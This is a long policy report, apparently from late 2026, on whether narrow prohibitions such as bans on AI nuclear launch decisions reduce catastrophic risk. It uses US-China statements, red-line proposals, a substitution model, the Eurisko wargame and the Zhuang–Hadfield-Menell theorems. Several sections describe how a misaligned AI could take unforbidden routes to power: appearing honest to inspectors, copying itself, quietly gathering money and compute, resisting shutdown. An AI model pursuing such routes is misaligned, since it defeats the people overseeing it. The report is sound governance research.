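# Whether Narrow Prohibitions on AI Reduce Catastrophic Risk When They Leave Other Routes Open

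## What narrow prohibitions on AI forbid and what they leave open

A narrow prohibition on artificial intelligence bars an AI system, or the people who run it, from one specified kind of act. The best-known example is the rule that no AI may decide to launch nuclear weapons. The presidents of the United States and China endorsed a version of it in November 2024. Two years later, according to the US Treasury Secretary, the two countries' presidents reached a looser understanding about "major military actions" in general. Scientists and campaigners have proposed longer lists of forbidden acts, including self-copying and helping with biological weapons.

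Rules of this kind appeal to rivals because neither side has to slow its AI programme, open its laboratories or explain what its systems are for. Broader agreements have also fared badly recently. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, points out in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text. The centre thinks agreement may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in either field alone.

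The narrowness of these rules is also the reason to doubt that they reduce catastrophic risk. A rule that only forbids an AI system from launching missiles leaves open many other ways to cause a catastrophe. Whether a narrow rule makes a catastrophe less likely depends on exactly what it covers and what would have happened without it.

### What "unbounded" means

In this report, catastrophic risk is the probability of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. A route is a sequence of acts that leads to such harm. A prohibition closes a route if it forbids an act that the route requires and people obey the ban.

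A prohibition is unbounded when it limits neither the system's objectives nor any act it doesn't list. The term describes the rule, not the AI's power. Suppose a military planning system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it aims to gain control over the government it works for. A ban on AI launch decisions does not change that aim. Nor does it forbid the system to defraud banks, copy itself onto rented servers or slant its advice to ministers, though other laws may cover some of those acts.

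Such a rule is also a promise made by governments, which does not by itself restrain an AI system. Governments have to put it into practice, for instance by keeping launch equipment disconnected from any AI system or by training the system to refuse. The rule protects against a misaligned system only as well as those measures work.

### Four other kinds of rule

A list of permitted acts, unlike a list of prohibitions, forbids everything it leaves out. If a hospital's scheduling system may only read the bed register and propose a rota, then harmful acts that nobody foresaw are already forbidden. But people want general-purpose AI agents largely because the agents can do things that nobody listed beforehand, so a rival power would give up much of their value by accepting a permitted list.

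A cap on capability restricts what an AI system is able to do, regardless of what it actually does. A developer breaches the cap by building the system, before anyone is harmed. Governments have mostly chosen to restrict how systems are used instead. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They found that prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Waiting for harm is tolerable in a rule about fraud but a serious defect in a rule about mass death, unless the forbidden act comes early enough for someone to intervene.

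A ban on superintelligence is broader still. Superintelligence usually means a system much more capable than the most capable humans in most or all domains, and a ban that held would close every route that needs such a system, including routes nobody has thought of. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for one in November 2026 together with a pause in advanced AI development, as VOA reported. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. When US officials speak of limits on "SI", they do not mean limits on superintelligence in the sense just given.)

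Verifying the objectives of AI systems would address the source of the problem. If the United States and China could each confirm that the other's systems had safe objectives, a list of forbidden acts would matter much less. Neither country can do this, for reasons that are primarily technical and only secondarily political.

### Why a rival cannot read a system's objectives

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights; developers don't write them. It starts from roughly random values, runs the network on examples, scores the outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a network that performs well.

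The file containing a trained network's weights has no stated goal in it. In a handwritten chess program, an inspector could find the objective in the lines that count the pieces and score a position. Whatever aims a trained network has are spread across its weights in a form that nobody chose or labelled. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, can identify some internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, but they cannot yet reliably determine from a leading model's weights what it will pursue.

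Watching the system's behaviour only partly makes up for this, because different aims can produce the same behaviour. A system that wants to be honest and a system that wants to appear honest until the inspectors leave will give the same answers while the inspectors are there. The experts who met in London in December 2025 for a closed discussion of AI red lines listed this as a "black box problem". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the record of that meeting of 76 people from 16 countries, describes a basic scientific gap in understanding the true goals of powerful systems, such that a system could pass its tests while pursuing something else. (The record presents its list as ideas with notable support in the room, and does not claim full consensus.)

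A rival government faces these difficulties and others. The developer has the weights and training records and can run any test it likes. A foreign inspector would need the same access to what may be a military secret, plus some assurance that the model inspected is the one in use and won't be retrained soon afterward. By contrast, negotiators can describe an act such as a missile launch in a sentence, because it has a time, a place and a chain of command, although checking that no AI made the decision is a separate difficulty.

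### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

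Read as a prohibition, the sentence rules out only leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to an AI system. For every other military use of AI, the two leaders stressed only the need to weigh the risks and develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner", which forbids no specific use. This leaves militaries free to use AI for early warning, intelligence analysis, target selection and drafting options for a president, and it places no limits on the design of AI systems.

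Sources disagree about how much that leaves open. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into their nuclear command systems as well as their conventional forces. It warns of commanders under time pressure choosing from a menu of responses that an algorithm drew up. A human still makes the decision in that scenario, so both governments keep their commitment. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI quickly but keeping it out of nuclear decisions. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as part of a decision. If the term covers only the final order, the 2024 statement keeps that order in human hands, but AI may come to shape the steps before it. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats the commitment as only a starting point, partly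 for this reason. Analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that it is a valuable first step but that much work remains.

The wording is also softer than later retellings suggest, because it affirms a need without accepting an obligation. As late as November 2026, Perry World House wrote that governments had found it easy to disavow the scenario of an AI launching a weapon but had made no formal commitment to renounce it.

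Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the Chinese statement, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and the American one, which announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure forbids an act. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that they include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. Trump put it more bluntly in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

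The nearest thing to a new prohibition came out of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the evidence for it is thin. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described it in a television interview the following day. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, carried three formulations from that interview, and they do not say the same thing:

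- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Taken literally, the first formula covers every military decision, even the path of a single drone. The second covers only "major" actions, which nobody has defined. The last covers the launch of an operation but not what machines may do once it is under way. All of them are weaker than the nuclear statement in one respect, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. The safest reading is that the understanding forbids an AI system from starting a major military operation with no human taking part. It leaves open smaller actions, autonomy during an operation, and plans that a machine writes and an officer signs. It is unclear whether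 a cyberattack on a power grid counts as a major military action.

The Chinese side has not confirmed even that much. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Xinhua's account contains no ban on any military act and presents the remark as Xi's own position. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work. Trump did speak of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

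Bessent said the understanding has nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead". Frudd also recounts that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones. Nothing in Bessent's wording prohibits this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

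### What experts and campaigners have proposed

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each tried to set sharper limits. Brookings published their proposals together as *Advancing human control of military AI*, and the Straits Times summarised them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding independently on the use of nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

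The proposals are mainly meant to prevent an accident. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might have minutes to judge whether its rival intended the attack. The proposals suit that danger well, but they leave much else unrestricted, including the same cyberattacks when a human orders them. Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the same words to justify quite different degrees of machine autonomy. Bessent's word "involved" is a fair example of this ambiguity. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

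The Beijing red lines go further and are a different sort of document. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued them in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

| Red line | What it rules out | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Copying and improvement that a human approves and assists |
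| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | Any increase that is not undue |
| Weapon development | Systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Help that falls short of "substantial" |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, on its own, attacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Attacks under human direction; attacks with minor effects |
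| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four | Occasional deception, or deception about other matters |

Only some of the five lines are narrow prohibitions. Three are caps on capability, because they limit what any system should "be able to" do. The rule on power seeking names no particular act. It would cover bribery, hoarding computers and winning elections, provided someone could say when an increase in influence becomes undue. That breadth lets it cover routes that a list of acts would miss, but it also makes the rule much harder to apply than one about missiles. The rule on deception comes close to regulating objectives, since it concerns what a system conceals about its own likely conduct. The scientists would require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines.

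The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a campaign to turn some list of this kind into international law. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign, which they launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Its supporters include more than 300 prominent figures and 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. It defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Rules on uses bind people, for example by forbidding them to delegate nuclear launch authority to AI or to use it for mass surveillance. Rules on behaviours concern what AI systems can do, such as replicate without authorisation or resist being switched off. The campaign gives examples of both but endorses none in particular, so what it would forbid and what it would leave open depend on a list that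 diplomats still have to write.

The call set a deadline of the end of 2026 for governments to have an agreement in operation, with robust enforcement. The campaign suggests more modest steps, in which states would do no more by then than open negotiations, through a resolution of the UN General Assembly or a joint statement by willing ministers. In a progress account written before a UN dialogue on AI governance planned for July 2026, the campaign listed six workshops in six months, contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and growing agreement about which dangers belong on the list. It reported no treaty and no start of treaty talks. In late November, the United States and China had a two-year-old nuclear statement and an unwritten understanding. An enforceable agreement looks unachievable in the remaining month.

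### A case with five routes

From here on, this report uses an invented case to show how much a narrow rule can do. The numbers in it are made up for illustration, and nobody knows how the real risk is divided among the different routes.

Suppose an AI system could cause a catastrophe by five routes, each carrying a fifth of the total risk, and two rival powers sign an agreement that bans the first two routes.

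| Route | Time from first step to irreversible harm | Under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear command | 1 day | Closed, if the ban holds |
| Attack on power grids | 10 days | Closed, if the ban holds |
| Engineered pathogen | 120 days | Open |
| Unnoticed build-up of money and computing power | 300 days | Open |
| Lawful political and economic influence | 1,500 days | Open |

The agreement's coverage, *c*, is the share of the original risk that came from the routes now closed. Here *c* is 0.4, so 60 per cent of the risk remains if nothing else changes.

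Something else may well change, because a system that finds one route closed may take another. The substitution rate, *s*, is the share of the risk on the closed routes that reappears on the open ones. The risk that remains, as a fraction of the original, is then

1 − *c* + *sc*.

With *s* at 0.5, half of the 40 per cent comes back and 80 per cent of the risk remains. With *s* at 1, all of it comes back and the agreement does not reduce the risk. People who feel safer because of a treaty may also neglect other precautions. If that raises the remaining risk by a proportion *f*, the false-assurance factor, the expression becomes (1 − *c* + *sc*)(1 + *f*). With *s* still at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, the result is 88 per cent. Most of the disagreement about narrow prohibitions can be expressed as disagreement about the sizes of *c*, *s* and *f*.

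The invented agreement covers more than anything now in force. The 2024 statement covers only nuclear command. Sisson's and Jiang's proposals would extend to attacks on power grids, but only those an AI starts without a human. To cover the pathogen, a government would need something like the Beijing line on weapons. To cover the build-up of money and computing power, it would need a rule like one that participants discussed at The Future Society's meeting, which would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud services. The last route consists of lawful acts, such as giving good advice, earning money and becoming indispensable, so a system that takes it may never do anything a government would think to prohibit.

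### Lower than what?

To say that a rule reduces risk is to compare it with something, and people in this debate often have different comparisons in mind.

One comparison is with a world that has no rule. The figure of 40 per cent assumes that both closed routes would have stayed open without the agreement. AI Frontiers gives a reason to doubt this for nuclear weapons. Leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to hand over launch decisions, and in China the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party's general secretary, already has operational authority over a launch. If that is right, a promise to keep humans in control is a shallow agreement that requires little more of its parties than they would have done without it, and it deserves little credit for the result. This is a good reason to doubt that a president would deliberately give an AI the launch codes.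 It is less convincing against a slow drift in which each new piece of automation seems harmless, or against a future leader who sees an advantage in speed during a crisis, and a rule that changes nothing today might still constrain states in those cases.

The narrow agreement can also be compared with a broader one that the same governments might have signed instead. Suppose the broader treaty would have closed four of the five routes, with no substitution and no false assurance, leaving 20 per cent of the risk where the narrow agreement leaves 60. If the broader treaty was really on offer and the narrow one took its place, risk is 40 points higher than it would have been, though still much lower than with no agreement. If the broader treaty never had a chance, the relevant comparison is with no agreement, and the narrow one reduces risk by 40 points. Between those extremes, the answer depends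 on how likely the broader treaty was and on whether signing the narrow one made it more or less likely.

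## The argument that a capable system will take another route

The 40-point reduction holds only if no risk moves from the closed routes to the open ones. Critics of narrow prohibitions think nearly all of it would. They argue that if governments forbid a capable AI system to launch missiles, it will reach the same end by some means nobody thought to forbid.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, called this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy" in an entry of that name on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI. In his example, programmers give a system the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and attach a large penalty to that act, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on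 the legal schedules, and it looks into inventing a new one. They rule out forcing any drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. After one more patch it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

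Each penalty removes one plan but leaves the goal that made it attractive. Similar plans tend to score well for the same reasons, so the system's next choice is often the most similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky expects a system to take another route only where it searches for means to an end, where the setting is too complex for anyone to list every plan similar to a banned one, and where people cannot state exactly what they value. The problem doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, because anyone can check every square and confirm that no other works like the centre. He also points to people who obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, though he calls them a poor analogy for algorithms. He prefers systems that work from a list of permitted strategies.

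A system might instead learn the purpose of a ban from examples. If the owner of a cleaning robot forbids it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break vases of any color. But it could also infer that it should keep the owner from complaining. How to make sure it draws the first conclusion is an open question.

Yudkowsky was writing about penalties inside a program, not treaties that bind governments, but his reasoning applies to both because a narrow prohibition does not change the system's objectives.

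Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied beneath the Arbital entry that he sees the problem as an argument against one type of design, a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of penalties. He thinks such a system "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so reasonable people won't build one. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, once worked out in detail, would also search for the best option. If Christiano is right, the systems a treaty covers may not look for loopholes, and experiments on current models could partly test this.

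### Four premises

Applied to an agreement between governments, the objection has four premises:

1. The danger comes from something that searches for routes.
2. A route that remains open serves it about as well as the one that closed.
3. It can find the open route and follow it to the end.
4. No forbidden act is a necessary step on every route.

If the argument's premises are all true, the agreement achieves almost nothing. But some are better supported than others, and how far each one holds depends on the kind of danger and how capable the system is.

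### Accidents do not look for another way

AI could contribute to a catastrophe through an accident, human misuse, or a misaligned system pursuing its own goal. The argument depends on something searching for another route, which does not happen in an accident.

Suppose an early-warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and an automated command system has the authority to respond. If a human must decide instead, some of these false alarms will be caught before they start a war. Preventing a war in this way does not make a catastrophe by another route, such as an engineered pathogen, more likely. The same is true of unintended escalation, in which two automated systems react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. For dangers of this kind, *s* is close to zero. A rule on nuclear launch can therefore make accidental war less likely even if it would never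 stop a system scheming against its operators. The limits that Sisson and Jiang proposed on attacks against nuclear command systems are mainly about accidents, so the objection hardly applies to them.

Setting *s* at exactly zero would be a mistake, however, because the people who run the systems adapt even though the accident doesn't.

A military barred from automating the launch decision might automate more of its early warning system to make up the lost minutes, which would shift some of the risk of error to that system.

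People who misuse AI look for alternatives. A group that cannot get help with a pathogen may try to attack a power grid instead. But the group has limited skill, money and patience, and may be attached to one method, so its substitution rate is probably well above 0 and well below 1. Research on displacement among criminals and terrorists offers some guidance on the rate.

Yudkowsky had the misaligned system in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the same danger in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself in advance against interference. Such a machine could get around a prohibition or break it. Breaking it lowers coverage but is not substitution, because a ban that does not hold has not closed a route.

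The effect of substitution is easy to calculate. The risk that remains is 1 − *c* + *sc* of the original, so the proportion removed is *c* − *sc*, or

*c*(1 − *s*).

With *c* at 0.4, as in the case with five routes, and with false assurance left out:

| Substitution rate (*s*) | Change in total risk |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Falls by 40% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 20% |
| 0.9 | Falls by 4% |
| 1 | None |
| 1.25 | Rises by 10% |

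A single value of *s* is an average over different dangers. Suppose that of the 40 points of risk on the closed routes, 20 come from accidents (*s* = 0), 10 from misuse (*s* = 0.5) and 10 from misaligned systems (*s* = 1). The agreement then removes 20 points of accident risk and 5 of misuse risk, 25 in all. If misaligned systems instead account for 32 of the 40 points, and accidents and misuse for 4 each, the agreement removes only 6. So two people who expect a misaligned system to behave in the same way can still disagree about how much the agreement would help, if only one of them thinks accidents are the main danger on the routes it closes.

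### How good is the second-best route?

Even a system that searches for another route may find only a worse one. Suppose a misaligned system aims at a catastrophe, knows its options and picks the route most likely to succeed. Its chance of success is *p*₁ on the best route and *p*₂ on the next best. If a ban closes the best route, the risk from this system falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, so the substitution rate is *p*₂/*p*₁. A ban on any other route leaves the risk unchanged, because the system would not have taken that route.

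The objection concerns capable systems in particular because this ratio rises with capability. In another invented example, a weak system has a 10 per cent chance of success on its best route and a 1 per cent chance on the next, so *s* is 0.1 and the ban removes nine-tenths of the danger. A much stronger system has chances of 99 and 95 per cent, so *s* is about 0.96. Greater capability pushes both chances towards certainty, so the difference between them shrinks even if the second route is still much harder than the first.

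On these assumptions *s* cannot exceed 1, because taking options away from a system that already picks the best one cannot improve its chances. The substitute can be more dangerous than the original only if the system was choosing by some standard other than harm, or choosing badly. A system trying to earn money might cause harm only as a side effect, and its next most profitable scheme might be more dangerous than the banned one. Or a system might choose badly by planning a conspicuous attack on power grids that defenders would stop within days, and a ban might push it towards building up money and computing power without anyone noticing.

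### A wargame whose organisers changed the rules

Some of the oldest evidence about whether a program can find another route comes from a wargame tournament. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote Eurisko, a program designed to discover useful rules of thumb in any field he described to it. *EURISKO* (1983) recounts how he applied it to a naval wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. The game's rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Eurisko simulated battles between candidate fleets, compared the winners with the losers, and turned the differences into new design rules.

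Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had one tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could keep fighting alone while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would effectively start again. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

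The organisers then responded with narrow prohibitions, changing the rules to remove the features that had won, for example by forbidding repairs during a battle, but leaving the object of the game the same. Many of Eurisko's best designs became illegal or useless. For 1982 it produced a fleet of very fast ships with no armour, and won again. Lenat reported elsewhere that the changes had opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a damaged ship that sank itself to avoid slowing the rest of the fleet.

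Eurisko was also good at obeying the letter of a rule. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. The program designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship.

The substitution rate, measured by tournaments won, was about 1, but it is less clear how much of this was the program's doing. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. He went through the results each morning, discarding rules of thumb he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thinks it likely that Lenat won the tournament and Eurisko merely did the tedious calculations. White_Flame, who found the source code in public archives in late 2023, writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat had kept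 it to himself, so outsiders had little chance to check. But even on the sceptical reading, a person with a search program twice found gaps in a long rulebook that its designers had missed, which is a concern for anyone drafting rules against human misuse.

Gaps were much easier to look for in the wargame than in the real world. Eurisko had the complete rules and could run simulated battles for about 1,300 hours at no risk. A system planning to seize power has no complete rulebook for human society, and a failed rehearsal could expose it. Lenat described the discoveries as loopholes in an unrealistic simulation, with little application to real naval design.

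### Chess engines that start without a piece

Chess provides better measurements of how well a superhuman player can make up for lost options. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, has several versions that specialise in playing with a handicap, or "odds", and they have been tested against some of the strongest human players. A version that starts without a queen still aims to win, but it has lost every plan that needs one.

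In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat a version of Leela Chess Zero playing without a knight, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, had one win, seven draws and six losses at the same handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that the developers had by then given the program a network trained specially for odds games. After nine months of improvement, the missing knight was a much smaller disadvantage.

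Larger handicaps have not been enough for most players to beat Leela in fast games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best at fast chess, lost 14 to 2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook, according to Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In early 2026 Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicapped versions of Leela on his home computers, offered a prize to the first strong titled player who could beat a version that gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Several grandmasters tried. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, with three minutes per game and one extra second per move.

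Humans do far better when they have time to think. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman compared rook-odds results at two speeds. On the international rating scale, where only the elite exceed 2700, Leela without a rook performed at about 2900 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters. In Jerusalem, where the humans had ninety minutes and Leela still moved at blitz speed, it performed at about 2320. It won 18 of those 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, but its opponents' average rating was only 2166. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even against it at that speed, and that a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even if it played without a knight instead. Blass (2025) reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that Benjamin, rated 2473, led a slow match at knight odds 4–3 with one game left, which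 guaranteed him at least a drawn match.

So a handicap can be decisive, even against an opponent that no human can match in an even game. Its value depends on the opponent's ability and how much time the defenders have. The player who benefits from the handicap also has to play carefully. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 per cent on the chess site's measure, and some players scored above 90 and lost.

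The chess comparison favors prohibitions in two ways that real life may not. A missing rook is gone, whereas an AI system may still be able to do what it is forbidden to do. Chess players also see the whole board and know from the start that they are opponents, which may not be true of people and an AI system. But governments can seek help from other AI systems, which the humans in these matches could not do.

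### What happens to whatever the list leaves out

A mathematical result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the objection more general. The paper models a robot whose designers tell it about only some of the things they care about.

In the model, the state of the world has a number of attributes, and people are better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The robot's goal includes some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot scores a state higher if an included attribute increases, and it keeps improving its score until it gets as close to the maximum as it can.

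Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to raise something in its goal, so the process would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four numbers may not add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and the designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement. The total rises to 20 by the time all four attributes stand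 at 5, and for this part of the process the designers would have thought the system was working. But the system keeps going, and if no attribute can fall below zero, it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, the other two at zero, and a total of 14.1.

The second theorem states that optimisation will eventually push people below any given level of well-being, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal of the kind described if and only if, for any chosen level of well-being, the set of achievable states at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, this condition means that a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

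The theorems don't apply directly to a treaty, because the robot has a list of things to increase and a treaty has a list of things to forbid. But the exchange in the proof is still possible under a treaty. If a treaty protects nuclear command and a misaligned system wants something else, the system can still trade away anything the treaty does not protect. It will do so without limit only if it always wants more, if what it wants competes with everything people value, and if nobody stops it. The model therefore does not fit an AI system that is content with a modest result. The theorems also don't establish how long the process takes, which matters because a harm that takes a century to develop leaves more room for correction than one that takes a week.

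Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. The first requires the robot to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in its score is a real gain. This resembles a list of permitted effects, and it is hard to achieve because the omitted attributes are many and mostly unknown. The second has people revise the goal at regular intervals so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. They can then guarantee improvement until those attributes matter no more than the next most important one. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, does not obstruct the revisions, and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. If the robot may be wasteful, people can guarantee no loss only by switching it off immediately.

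The need to add prohibitions quickly is a serious problem for diplomacy. A short list that governments could lengthen every month would give much better protection than a fixed one. Washington and Beijing took two years to move from a sentence about nuclear weapons to an unwritten understanding about major military actions. The wargame's organisers revised their rules every year, and the next fleet still won.

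### An act that every route needs

This argument does not apply if a prohibition forbids a bottleneck, meaning an act that every route requires. If the ban holds, it closes every route at once, so *c* is 1 and the risk cannot move to another route.

In the case with five routes, it is hard to find a bottleneck, meaning an act that every route requires. A system that is building up computing power unnoticed might have to copy itself onto outside servers, but a system that helps a human design a pathogen wouldn't, nor would one that gains lawful influence while its owners willingly keep it running. More of the routes might require the system to deceive its operators, but it wouldn't need to deceive an operator who wants the harmful result. Banning an act that three routes share is still useful, because it covers more than banning an act that only one requires.

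The acts that appear on nearly every route also tend to be the hardest to define precisely. Every misaligned system that ends up in control must have gained power, but the Beijing red line on power seeking is hard to apply because it doesn't specify a particular act. Drafters may have to choose between a clear rule that leaves most routes open and a broad rule that is too vague to apply.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

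The organisers of the Global Call presented their campaign on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, in a post titled *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. A commenter raised this objection, arguing that the most important red line would have to be superintelligence itself, and that bans on using weapons or self-replicating might do little to control AI systems that surpassed humans as humans surpass animals. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, agreed in part, but replied that a red line should also apply to the precursors of such a system, and that this is why the campaign's examples include self-improvement.

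He replies that a rule against self-improvement would probably not restrain a superintelligence that already existed, but might hold while systems are still weak enough for people to enforce it. If a superintelligence could arise only through AI systems that improve their successors, the rule would close every route that needs a superintelligence, without anyone having to list those routes.

The commenter doubted that anyone could draw the line in practice. AI developers already use AI to write code, help design hardware and run evaluations. A rule against all of that would forbid much of their ordinary work, so it would presumably have to target only fully autonomous self-improvement. A company could then avoid the rule, with little loss of speed, by having a human approve whatever the machine proposed. The campaign's example leaves this option open because it forbids systems that can significantly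 improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The commenter suggested limiting capability instead, based on how well AI agents perform long real-world tasks such as running a small business.

Other proposals put the line in different places. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes a declaration by Nobel laureates that would prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless people have the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. Somebody would have to judge whether the means of halting would work, so a signature alone would not meet this test. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the prohibition would last until there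 was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

Human developers might also take another route around a ban on self-improvement. If they could reach superintelligence by building larger models and doing the research themselves, the ban would only slow them down. The commenter also asked whether even a well-defined threshold would prevent superintelligence or only delay it.

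## How AI agents behave when an act is forbidden

Christiano expected that sensible developers would not build systems that treat every ban as an obstacle to plan around. Researchers have since tested how actual systems respond to bans. Most of these tests use AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or an email account to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The experimenters give the agent a goal, forbid the act that would achieve it, and record what the agent does.

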